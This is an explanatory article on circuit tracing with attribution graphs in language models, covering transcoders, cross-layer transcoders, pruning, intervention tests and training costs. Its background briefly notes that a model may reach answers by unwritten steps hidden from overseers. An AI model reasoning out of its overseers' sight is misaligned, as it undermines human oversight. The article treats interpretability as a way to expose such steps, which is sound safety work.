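# Circuit tracing in language models with attribution graphs: what it can and cannot analyse

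## Background: features, circuits and token positions

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining how a language model reached a particular answer to a particular prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a map of which internal parts of the model influenced which others between the prompt and the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presented the technique in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They developed it on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

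Circuit tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the computations of neural networks in terms that people can follow. Training adjusts a language model's weights until it predicts text well, but the procedure it learns is undocumented. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares working out that procedure to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Part of the motive is safety. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may reach an answer by steps it never writes out, and that a faithful circuit could expose those steps to the people who oversee it.

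### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token's place in the sequence is its token position. The same word can become one token or several. Elhage and colleagues mention that a tokenizer may store "Ralph" with a space in front of it as one token, but split it into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it. Two sentences with the same number of words can therefore have different numbers of token positions, which makes them harder to compare position by position.

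At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token, and each layer reads from it and adds something to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer computes

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

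where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads. Layers only add, so the vector at any point is exactly the embedding plus everything that earlier layers wrote, and a researcher can ask how much of it came from which part. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the likeliest continuation.

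The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the MLP layers at "in" can use information from "Colosseum" only after attention has moved it to that position.

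An attention head does this in two parts that researchers can study separately. The query-key part (QK) determines where the head draws from. It compares a query vector at the receiving position $i$ with a key vector at each position $j$ up to that point, and turns the matches into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The output-value part (OV) determines what the head moves:

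$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

An attention head's matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ are the same for every prompt, but its attention pattern changes with the prompt and contains all of the head's nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again using the recorded patterns. If the model has only attention layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from individual tokens. Attribution graphs also use recorded attention patterns, so they show what information attention moved but not why it attended to those positions.

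### From neurons to features

Neurons, the obvious units for a map of the model, often work poorly because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Knowing that one neuron increased another's activation explains little when nobody can say what either represents.

A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training tiny networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and recover it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions, and features that are active most of the time, the network stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When the features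 are rare, it stores extra ones in directions that are no longer at right angles. An active feature then looks like a faint trace of some others, but the ReLU and the bias $b$ can filter out faint traces, and rare features are seldom active together. The paper left open how far these results apply to real networks.

If concepts are directions rather than single neurons, researchers can train a second network to look for those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, encodes it as a much longer list of numbers, $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Researchers train it to keep the reconstruction error small while leaving nearly all entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, active on few inputs and often recognisable as a concept. The set of learned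 features is called a dictionary.

SAEs have a drawback for circuit analysis because they decompose activations at a single point in the model. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through the layer's thousands of neurons, and the effect depends on what else is active. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one input may show that this feature helps activate some feature after the MLP layer, but not whether it always has that effect or whether English surnames would do the same on another input.

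A transcoder has the same build and a different target. It receives what the MLP layer receives, and has to predict what the MLP layer puts out. Its training loss is

$$\| \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \|^2 + \lambda \| z(x) \|_1$$

where the first term penalises errors, the second penalises active features $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The transcoder thus decomposes a computation. Once it stands in for the MLP layer, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $k$ at the same token position is a simple product, $z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_k)$: the activation of the earlier feature, times the match between the direction it writes ($d_i$) and the direction the later feature reads ($e_k$). Only the activation depends on the prompt. The match follows from the trained weights and is the same for every input.

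Transcoder features do not seem harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which kind each feature was. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The transcoder only imitates the original MLP layer, though, and could produce the right output through a different computation.

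Work from 2026 has weakened the case against building circuits from neurons. In the model Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement (why "The parents" leads to "are" and not "is") to about 200 neurons. That circuit scored close to perfect on faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value. It was also about as compact as circuits of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's outputs to represent neurons. Using the neuron activations themselves, before the layer's final matrix multiplication, gave circuits about a hundred times smaller.

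Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many learned features in 13 publicly available transcoders each closely match one neuron. These near-copies account for around half of all feature activity in late layers. Neurons were about as readable as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but more mixed over their full range. Transcoders did clearly better on narrow concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature actually responded to its phrase in about 76% of cases, and the selected neuron in almost none. A dictionary is therefore still useful, mainly for specific and rare concepts, but "neurons are unreadable" is too strong a reason for training one.

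### Two families of circuits

The word "circuit" has two common uses. In the older one, a circuit is specific to a task. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest part of a model's computation graph that carries out that task. Its pieces are usually whole attention heads and MLP layers, and researchers find them mainly by activation patching.

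*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved version. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every layer or head of interest.

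In activation patching, copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two results can differ. If a component works only when it receives input from both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. Patching also detects only what differs between the original prompt and the second, or counterfactual, prompt, so the choice of counterfactual prompt limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if one prompt names Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, patching finds the components that distinguish these two people but misses any that handle political leaders in general.

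Patching $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $n \times k$ runs of the model, by the count in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ at the same position, Haklay and colleagues write it as

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^T\, \nabla_v M$$

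Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt and $z_u^*$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. $M$ is the quantity of interest, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and the gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how sensitive $M$ is to small changes in the input of $v$. Computing these values for all such connections takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

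However, a swap between prompts is often too large a change for the estimate to be accurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimated effects correlated only weakly with those from real patching (R² = 0.27) and were roughly twice as large. The method still found better circuits than the slower patching search it was meant to replace, so a crude ranking of connections was apparently good enough.

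To get from single prompts to a task, these methods average their scores over a dataset. Averaging position by position makes sense only under position alignment, that is, when the same token position plays the same role in every prompt. (Alignment in this sense has nothing to do with a model's goals.)

An attribution graph explains a model's output on one prompt only. Its nodes include the features active at particular token positions, the input tokens and the candidate outputs, and each edge gives the direct linear contribution of one node to another. Building the graph doesn't require a counterfactual prompt or a prior guess about which steps matter, so it can reveal steps that nobody thought to look for.

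| | Component circuit for a task | Attribution graph for a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attention heads and MLP layers, sometimes neurons or features | Transcoder features, each at one token position |
| Input | A dataset of prompts, usually with counterfactual prompts | One prompt |
| Trained dictionary | Not needed for heads, MLP layers or neurons | Normally needed; raw neurons can stand in |
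| Position alignment | Needed within each pair of prompts for patching, and across the dataset for scores by position | Not needed to draw the graph; needed to patch in activations from another prompt |

The two categories overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also builds task circuits from SAE features, which greatly changes the number of units to search. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 234 components and 239,616 MLP neurons, and between about 10,700 and 31,100 SAE features receive a nonzero score on a single example. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues need no dictionary, and their method can score neurons with or without counterfactual prompts.

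Both families grew out of work on image models around 2020, in which Olah and colleagues described a circuit as a set of directions in activation space and the weights between them. Elhage and colleagues applied this approach to transformers in 2021, but only to toy models without MLP layers, because they had made much less progress on MLP layers. Researchers then used patching to trace circuits for individual tasks by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023, and attribution patching reduced the computation this required. These searches located components but did not explain what they computed. In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues returned to interpretable units by tracing circuits through transcoders, as did Ge and colleagues. Ameisen and colleagues built on this work in March 2025 with the attribution graph, which uses features that write to later layers as well as their own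 and has separate nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Later that year Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported that several teams had re-implemented the method, mostly on small open models, and that users of the public website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text.

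## Building an attribution graph: the acronym prompt

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The organisation is fictional, but their 18-layer research model, 18L, completes the acronym with "DAG" with 99% probability. The model's tokenizer marks capitals with a "Caps Lock" token, so the prompt ends in an opening bracket, the Caps Lock token and "n". The three missing letters form a single token, "dag". An attribution graph explains one output token, so a single graph can cover the whole completion. To produce the token, the model has to bring the initials of three earlier words to the last token position and combine them in the right order.

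### The cross-layer transcoder

A graph of features requires a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and some token position, and $y^{\ell}$ the output of the model's own MLP layer there. The CLT computes its feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and its reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the MLP output as

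$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction it reads from the residual stream. The dot product of the two is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU sets the activation to zero if the pre-activation is below a threshold, and otherwise to the pre-activation itself. The second equation sums what the features in layers 1 to $\ell$ write to layer $\ell$.

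A "digital" feature in layer 1 therefore has one encoder vector but 17 decoder vectors, one for each MLP layer in 18L (layer 0 has no MLP). If several later layers repeat or amplify the same information, this one feature can account for all of them. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) would need another feature in each of those layers, which would make the paths through the graph longer.

The CLT learns all its features together by minimising two terms:

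$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

As in an ordinary transcoder's loss, the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features. The researchers choose both $c$ and $\lambda$. Because tanh rises quickly and then levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors, $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$, because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. In the largest CLT for 18L, which has 10 million features, an average of 88 are active at each token position.

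Neither term rewards the CLT for following the model's own steps, so Ameisen and colleagues rely on experiments after training to check them.

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers, and attention works as usual. At each MLP layer, the CLT computes the features that read at that layer. It then replaces the MLP output with the sum of what these features and those from earlier layers write to that layer.

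Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model by comparing its most likely next token with 18L's on a varied set of text snippets. They kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the result. With the largest CLT, the two models agreed on about 50% of these tokens. One reason they didn't agree more often is that errors compound. The CLT learned from 18L's activations, but in the replacement model its earlier errors distort the activations it receives later.

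A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and its normalisation denominators. (Each layer divides the vectors it receives by a measure of their size, and the denominator is that measure.) The local replacement model uses the CLT features, but takes the attention patterns and denominators from the recording. At every layer and token position it also adds back whatever the CLT missed:

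$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}, \qquad e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

Every layer now receives the same input as in the original run, so errors no longer compound and the final logits match exactly. But the match holds only on the prompt that supplied the error terms, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from that point.

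Even a CLT with random weights would give an exact match, because the error terms would supply nearly everything, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. The CLT's quality depends on how much of the computation passes through features rather than error terms, and on whether the features affect one another as they do in the original model.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph has four types of node:

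- Output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. Ameisen and colleagues include enough tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. On the acronym prompt, "dag" is enough by itself.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, each at one token position. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes.
- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt.
- Error nodes stand for the error terms $e^{\ell}$, one for each layer and token position. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

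An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features, and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are their token positions. The vector on the left is the one the source writes at layer $\ell$, and the vector on the right is the target's encoder vector. The sum covers all the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The weight is "virtual" because it is derived from other weights and, when attention is involved, from the prompt, rather than stored in the model.

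The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ between them is the frozen Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives the change in the residual stream at the target's position and layer for a small change at the source's position and layer. The triangle indicates that the calculation treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. A change can then only move up the residual stream at the same token position or be carried to another position by an attention head. A step through head $h$ multiplies the vector by the recorded attention weight and the head's output-value matrix. Apart from the fixed scaling by the denominators, the Jacobian is the sum over all routes that such steps can form.

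For example, a feature on "Digital" can affect a feature at the last token position only if at least one attention head moves the first feature's output there. If the two features are at the same position, they can also interact through the residual stream alone. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated this interaction as a product of activations and directions.

Other edges are computed in the same way. An embedding or an error term enters the formula directly as a vector. For an output node, the direction that raises the token's logit is used as the encoder vector. In a graph built from PLTs, each feature writes to only one layer, so the sum reduces to a single term, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. One backward pass gives all the incoming edges of one target, so the computation needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. The open-source library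 *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for models with ready-made transcoders, displays them in a browser and lets users change feature values. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library's release and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

### Why the edges add up

The pre-activation $h_t$ of a feature is the match between its encoder vector and the residual stream. The residual stream is itself a sum of the token's embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of earlier layers. With fixed attention weights and denominators, each attention output is a weighted sum of vectors from the layer below. One can therefore trace each of those vectors back through the layers in the same way, until only embeddings and MLP outputs remain. Every MLP output is in turn a sum of feature contributions and an error term, so

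$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

where the sum covers every node with an edge into $t$. Constant offsets in the model or the transcoder, known as biases, need a place of their own. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same decomposition to image-generating diffusion models, collects them in a single number outside the graph.

Without freezing the attention weights and normalisation denominators, a feature's input could not be written as a sum of separate contributions from its sources. A stronger "digital" feature could change the attention weight from the last position to "Digital", and since attention weights sum to one, the contributions from all other positions would change too. Normalisation has a similar effect, because a larger contribution from one source increases the denominator and shrinks the other contributions. Using the recorded values avoids having to choose among several defensible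 ways to divide the credit among the sources, none of which follows from the model alone.

A small invented example illustrates the arithmetic. A feature T has three inputs:

| Source | Contribution to T | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 1.0 | 59% |
| Feature Q | −0.4 | 24% |
| Error node | 0.3 | 18% |

The contributions add up to a pre-activation of 0.9. If T's threshold is 0.5, T's activation is also 0.9, and it would be 1.3 without Q. To compare the importance of the inputs, we drop the signs and divide each number by the new total, 1.7. The last column shows the resulting influence shares, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. By this measure, Q is an important input even though it inhibits T, and 18% of T's input is unexplained.

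Real features have many more inputs. At the last position of the acronym prompt, 18L has an active feature that the researchers label "say _DA_", because it tends to fire in acronyms where "DA" follows one or more opening letters, such as SEDA or ERDA. Their interactive graph lists 35 inputs to this feature as signed shares. Four features on "Analytics" supply 25% of the input, and three on "Digital" supply 16%. The "Group" features have almost no net effect, as expected for a feature about the letters D and A. Error nodes make up 14%, and one from layer 12 is the third-largest input. These nodes can't be traced back any further, so the source of part of this important step is unknown, even in the paper's introductory example.

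### Influence, completeness and pruning

With about a hundred active features at every token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most of these edges hardly affect the output, but the direct edges alone don't show which ones can be removed, because a feature may influence the output mainly through other features.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate indirect influence. They turn all edges into shares, as in the table above, so that the inputs of each node sum to one. From here on, $A$ stands for the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of $A^2$ gives the combined strength of all two-step paths between two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its shares. Adding up paths of every length gives

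$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. All edges run from earlier to later parts of the model, so the graph contains no loops and the series ends after the longest path. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the row of $B$ for the output token. If the graph has several output nodes, the researchers average their rows and weight them by the tokens' probabilities.

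In the same invented example, suppose T supplies 50% of the output node's input and P supplies another 20% directly. P's influence on the output is then 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.49. More than half of that influence goes through T, and a ranking by direct edges would leave it out. Influence ignores signs, so a node whose positive and negative effects on the output cancel can still rank high.

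Two scores use these quantities to measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes, weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of total path strength at the output that comes from paths that start at prompt tokens, not at error nodes.

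The replacement score is stricter than completeness. In an invented chain of four steps from the prompt to the output, suppose each step receives 90% of its input from the step before and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, but only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of the path strength traces back to the prompt. Real graphs have a similar gap. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average completeness of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for a newer type of CLT. Both scores measure how much the features account for, so a CLT that reproduces the MLP layers' outputs by a different calculation could still score well.

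Pruning uses the same influence values. The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the strongest edges up to about 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to get graphs of a manageable size. Other researchers have used different thresholds. For instance, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps 95% of the edge effect.

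Pruning with the default settings typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The researchers show what the graph loses on another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG". When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
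|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default threshold, a person can inspect every node, but about 30% of the weighted input to those nodes comes from errors or removed nodes. Cutting the graph to 27 nodes makes it easier to survey but raises that share to 42%. On longer prompts, researchers can avoid computing the full graph. They start at the output, estimate which nodes have the most influence, compute the inputs to those nodes, and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes.

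### Labels and supernodes

To interpret each remaining feature node, the researchers looked at the texts on which the feature was most active, the tokens it promoted or suppressed, and its neighbours in the graph. They sometimes started from labels suggested by a language model, but found human labels more reliable.

Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to particular words. One is active on "digital" and related forms such as "digitize". Many features in late layers promote particular tokens, and the researchers name them after those tokens. They labelled one "say dag" because the next token in its examples is nearly always "dag". Those examples have little to do with acronyms and include the Dutch surname Mesdag, a coating called Aquadag, and the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. Features in middle layers are harder to label. One is active on the first letter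 of capitalised strings that don't look like acronyms, and it suppresses letters that would continue an acronym. The researchers could find nothing else its examples had in common, and labelled it only tentatively as suppressing acronyms.

Several features often play the same role. Three features are active on "Digital", and they differ in the capitalisation and contexts they respond to. For this prompt, only the initial D matters, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues group such features into a supernode and treat it as one unit. They want its members to support each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. To calculate the edge between two supernodes, they add up the contributions from the source's members to each of the target's members, then average the results. Target members that receive more of their input from outside their own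 supernode get more weight in the average.

This grouping depends on the prompt and on what the researcher wants to show. In a prompt about electronics, the three "Digital" features might belong with features for computers. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or by their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work of grouping features by hand.

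The simplified graph for the acronym has three main paths, one for each initial. In the labels, an underscore stands for any letter. The "Digital" supernode promotes "say D_" at the last position, "Analytics" promotes "say _A", and "Group" promotes "say _G". The features for D and A also feed "say DA_", and all of these contribute to "say DAG" and then to the output "dag". Attention heads carry the information from each word to the last position, where CLT features turn it into a letter. Each supernode also has a direct edge to the output. Other features, which detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already starts with N, also have positive edges to "dag".

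In the graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the output, although its initial is already in the prompt and determines where the rest of the acronym should start. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. The graph cannot test this because its attention patterns are frozen. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to add this kind of influence to attribution graphs.

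The simplified diagram also omits by far the largest input to the "say dag" feature, which is negative. This input comes from a feature for "n" at the start of a word and accounts for 15% of the total, while the strongest positive input, from a "say D_" feature, accounts for 7%. Ameisen and colleagues say that such diagrams often omit necessary but unremarkable features, and they deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour a diagram explains by itself.

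### Checking the graph by intervention

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. If the graph is right, suppressing "Group" should weaken "say _G" and make "DAG" less likely, but have little effect on "say D_".

Changing a CLT feature is awkward because it writes to many layers. Adding a change to each of those layers during an ordinary run could count it twice. The change in layer 2 may already alter the output of layer 3, and the direct change to layer 3 would then come on top. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record every MLP output. For the second run they choose a last layer for the intervention. Up to that layer, they fix each MLP output at

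$$y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

that is, the recorded output plus the change that results from multiplying the feature's activation $a_s$ by a factor $M$. After the last patched layer, the MLP layers run normally and can respond to the change. The attention patterns stay as recorded throughout.

The interventions on the acronym prompt used $M = -1$, which reverses each activation in a supernode and so removes twice its usual contribution. Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. For each supernode, the intervention ended at whichever layer reduced the output logit the most.

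Suppressing "Group" in this way lowered the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely completion became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%, all of which contain "DA". Suppressing "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" also weakened the features for the corresponding initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "Say DA_", as expected from the graph, where that node combines both letters.

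Suppressing the "say _A" or "say DA_" supernode at $M = -1$ had only a minor effect on the output. "Say _A" contains a single feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affects the output mostly through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" at a factor of −5 did change the output.

The researchers also checked the graph by varying how many layers the patch covered. The graph indicates that the "Analytics" features affect "dag" mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which sit in layer 13 and above. Once the patch covers those layers, the outputs of the "say" features are fixed and can no longer pass the change on. When the researchers strongly suppressed individual "Analytics" features, they expected the effect on "dag" to level off before layer 13 and then decline as they extended the patch towards the final layer. The results followed this pattern.

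Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. An edge in the graph is the product of what one feature writes and what another reads, with fixed attention patterns in between. The intervention changes what the first feature writes, keeps the same attention patterns fixed, and measures how much of the change the second feature reads. Both calculations use the same vectors, so the result is almost guaranteed to agree with the graph. Agreement is certain when the patch ends at the layer where the target reads. In the invented example, reversing P changes its contribution to T from 1.0 to −1.0, so T's pre-activation falls from 0.9 to −1.1 and T switches off. T would switch off even if the CLT had learned features that the model doesn't use.

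Suppressing "Digital" is therefore almost guaranteed to weaken "say D_". Only later effects can test the graph, because they depend on how the model's own MLP layers respond to the change. If suppressing A weakens B, we can test the graph by checking whether the weaker B then reduces C and the output by as much as the graph predicts.

In the acronym graph, these two kinds of effect are hard to separate. "Say DA_" receives input through "say D_" and "say _A", but features in that supernode also have direct edges from "Digital" and "Analytics". Those direct edges make up about 40% of the input to the "say _DA_" feature. So part of the decline in "say DA_" would have occurred even if the intermediate steps did not exist in the model. The same applies to the output, since "Group" has a direct edge to "dag" as well as the path through "say _G". The fall from 99% to 1% shows that the "Group" features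 carry information the model needs to complete the acronym, but it is weaker evidence for the exact sequence of steps in the diagram.

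## Preparing a new model for tracing: training, cost and cheaper substitutes

The CLT behind the acronym graph works only for 18L, because the directions that its features read and write have no particular meaning in another model. Models also often differ in shape, so the directions don't fit. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, while Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. Even two models of the same shape couldn't share a dictionary, because training starts from random weights and nothing makes it produce the same direction for "digital" in both. A researcher who wants to trace a new model has to train a dictionary for it, find one that somebody else has trained, or work without one.

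Chat models are a partial exception, because a chat model starts from the weights of a base model and many directions survive the additional training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Gemma Scope 2*, which provides dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained each dictionary on the base model and then fine-tuned it on the chat version's answers to user prompts, which takes less training than starting again. One demonstration in the *circuit-tracer* library uses base-model transcoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B without any fine-tuning.

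Two training runs on the same model produce different dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run. With a million features, only about 22,000 did, slightly more than the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The larger dictionary mostly added features that had no close match in the other run. JumpReLU transcoders also have many recurring features that match no neuron, which Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain.

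### How much computation training takes

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

The estimates assume that an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, runs at half its theoretical speed. On a machine with eight H100s, the job would take a little over a day for the 2B model and about 20 days for the 9B model.

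A common rule of thumb roughly reproduces the estimate for Gemma 2 2B. Training a network takes about six operations per parameter and token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. Two million encoder vectors with 2,304 numbers each make 4.6 billion parameters. A feature in the first layer has 26 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one, so the average is 13.5 if every layer has the same number of features. That makes about 62 billion decoder parameters, and the total is

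$$6 \times (4.6 + 62) \times 10^9 \times 10^9 \approx 4.0 \times 10^{20}$$

The decoders account for about 93% of this cost. The CLT in this calculation has 67 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model it explains.

The estimate for Gemma 2 9B is about 18 times higher. Additional features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5, and the model's longer vectors and extra layers account for the remaining factor of about 2.4. Ameisen and colleagues lengthened training almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the dictionary for a single model nearly quadrupled the computation.

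Larger dictionaries reproduce the MLP layers more accurately. The 10-million-feature CLT for 18L had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% after about 3 billion training tokens. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Its error was still 21.7%, even with 235 active features per token position instead of 88, so it explains Haiku, the more capable model, less completely. If Haiku were the same size as Gemma 2 2B, the rule of thumb would put this training run at 240 times the estimate for Gemma, or around 50,000 H100 hours, and the figure would be higher for a larger model.

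### Storage, memory and network traffic

Training a CLT also requires the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer for all the training text. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing these for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes for a Llama model with a billion parameters. The model has 16 layers, each with two vectors of 2,048 numbers to store at two bytes per number, which comes to about 131 kilobytes per token.

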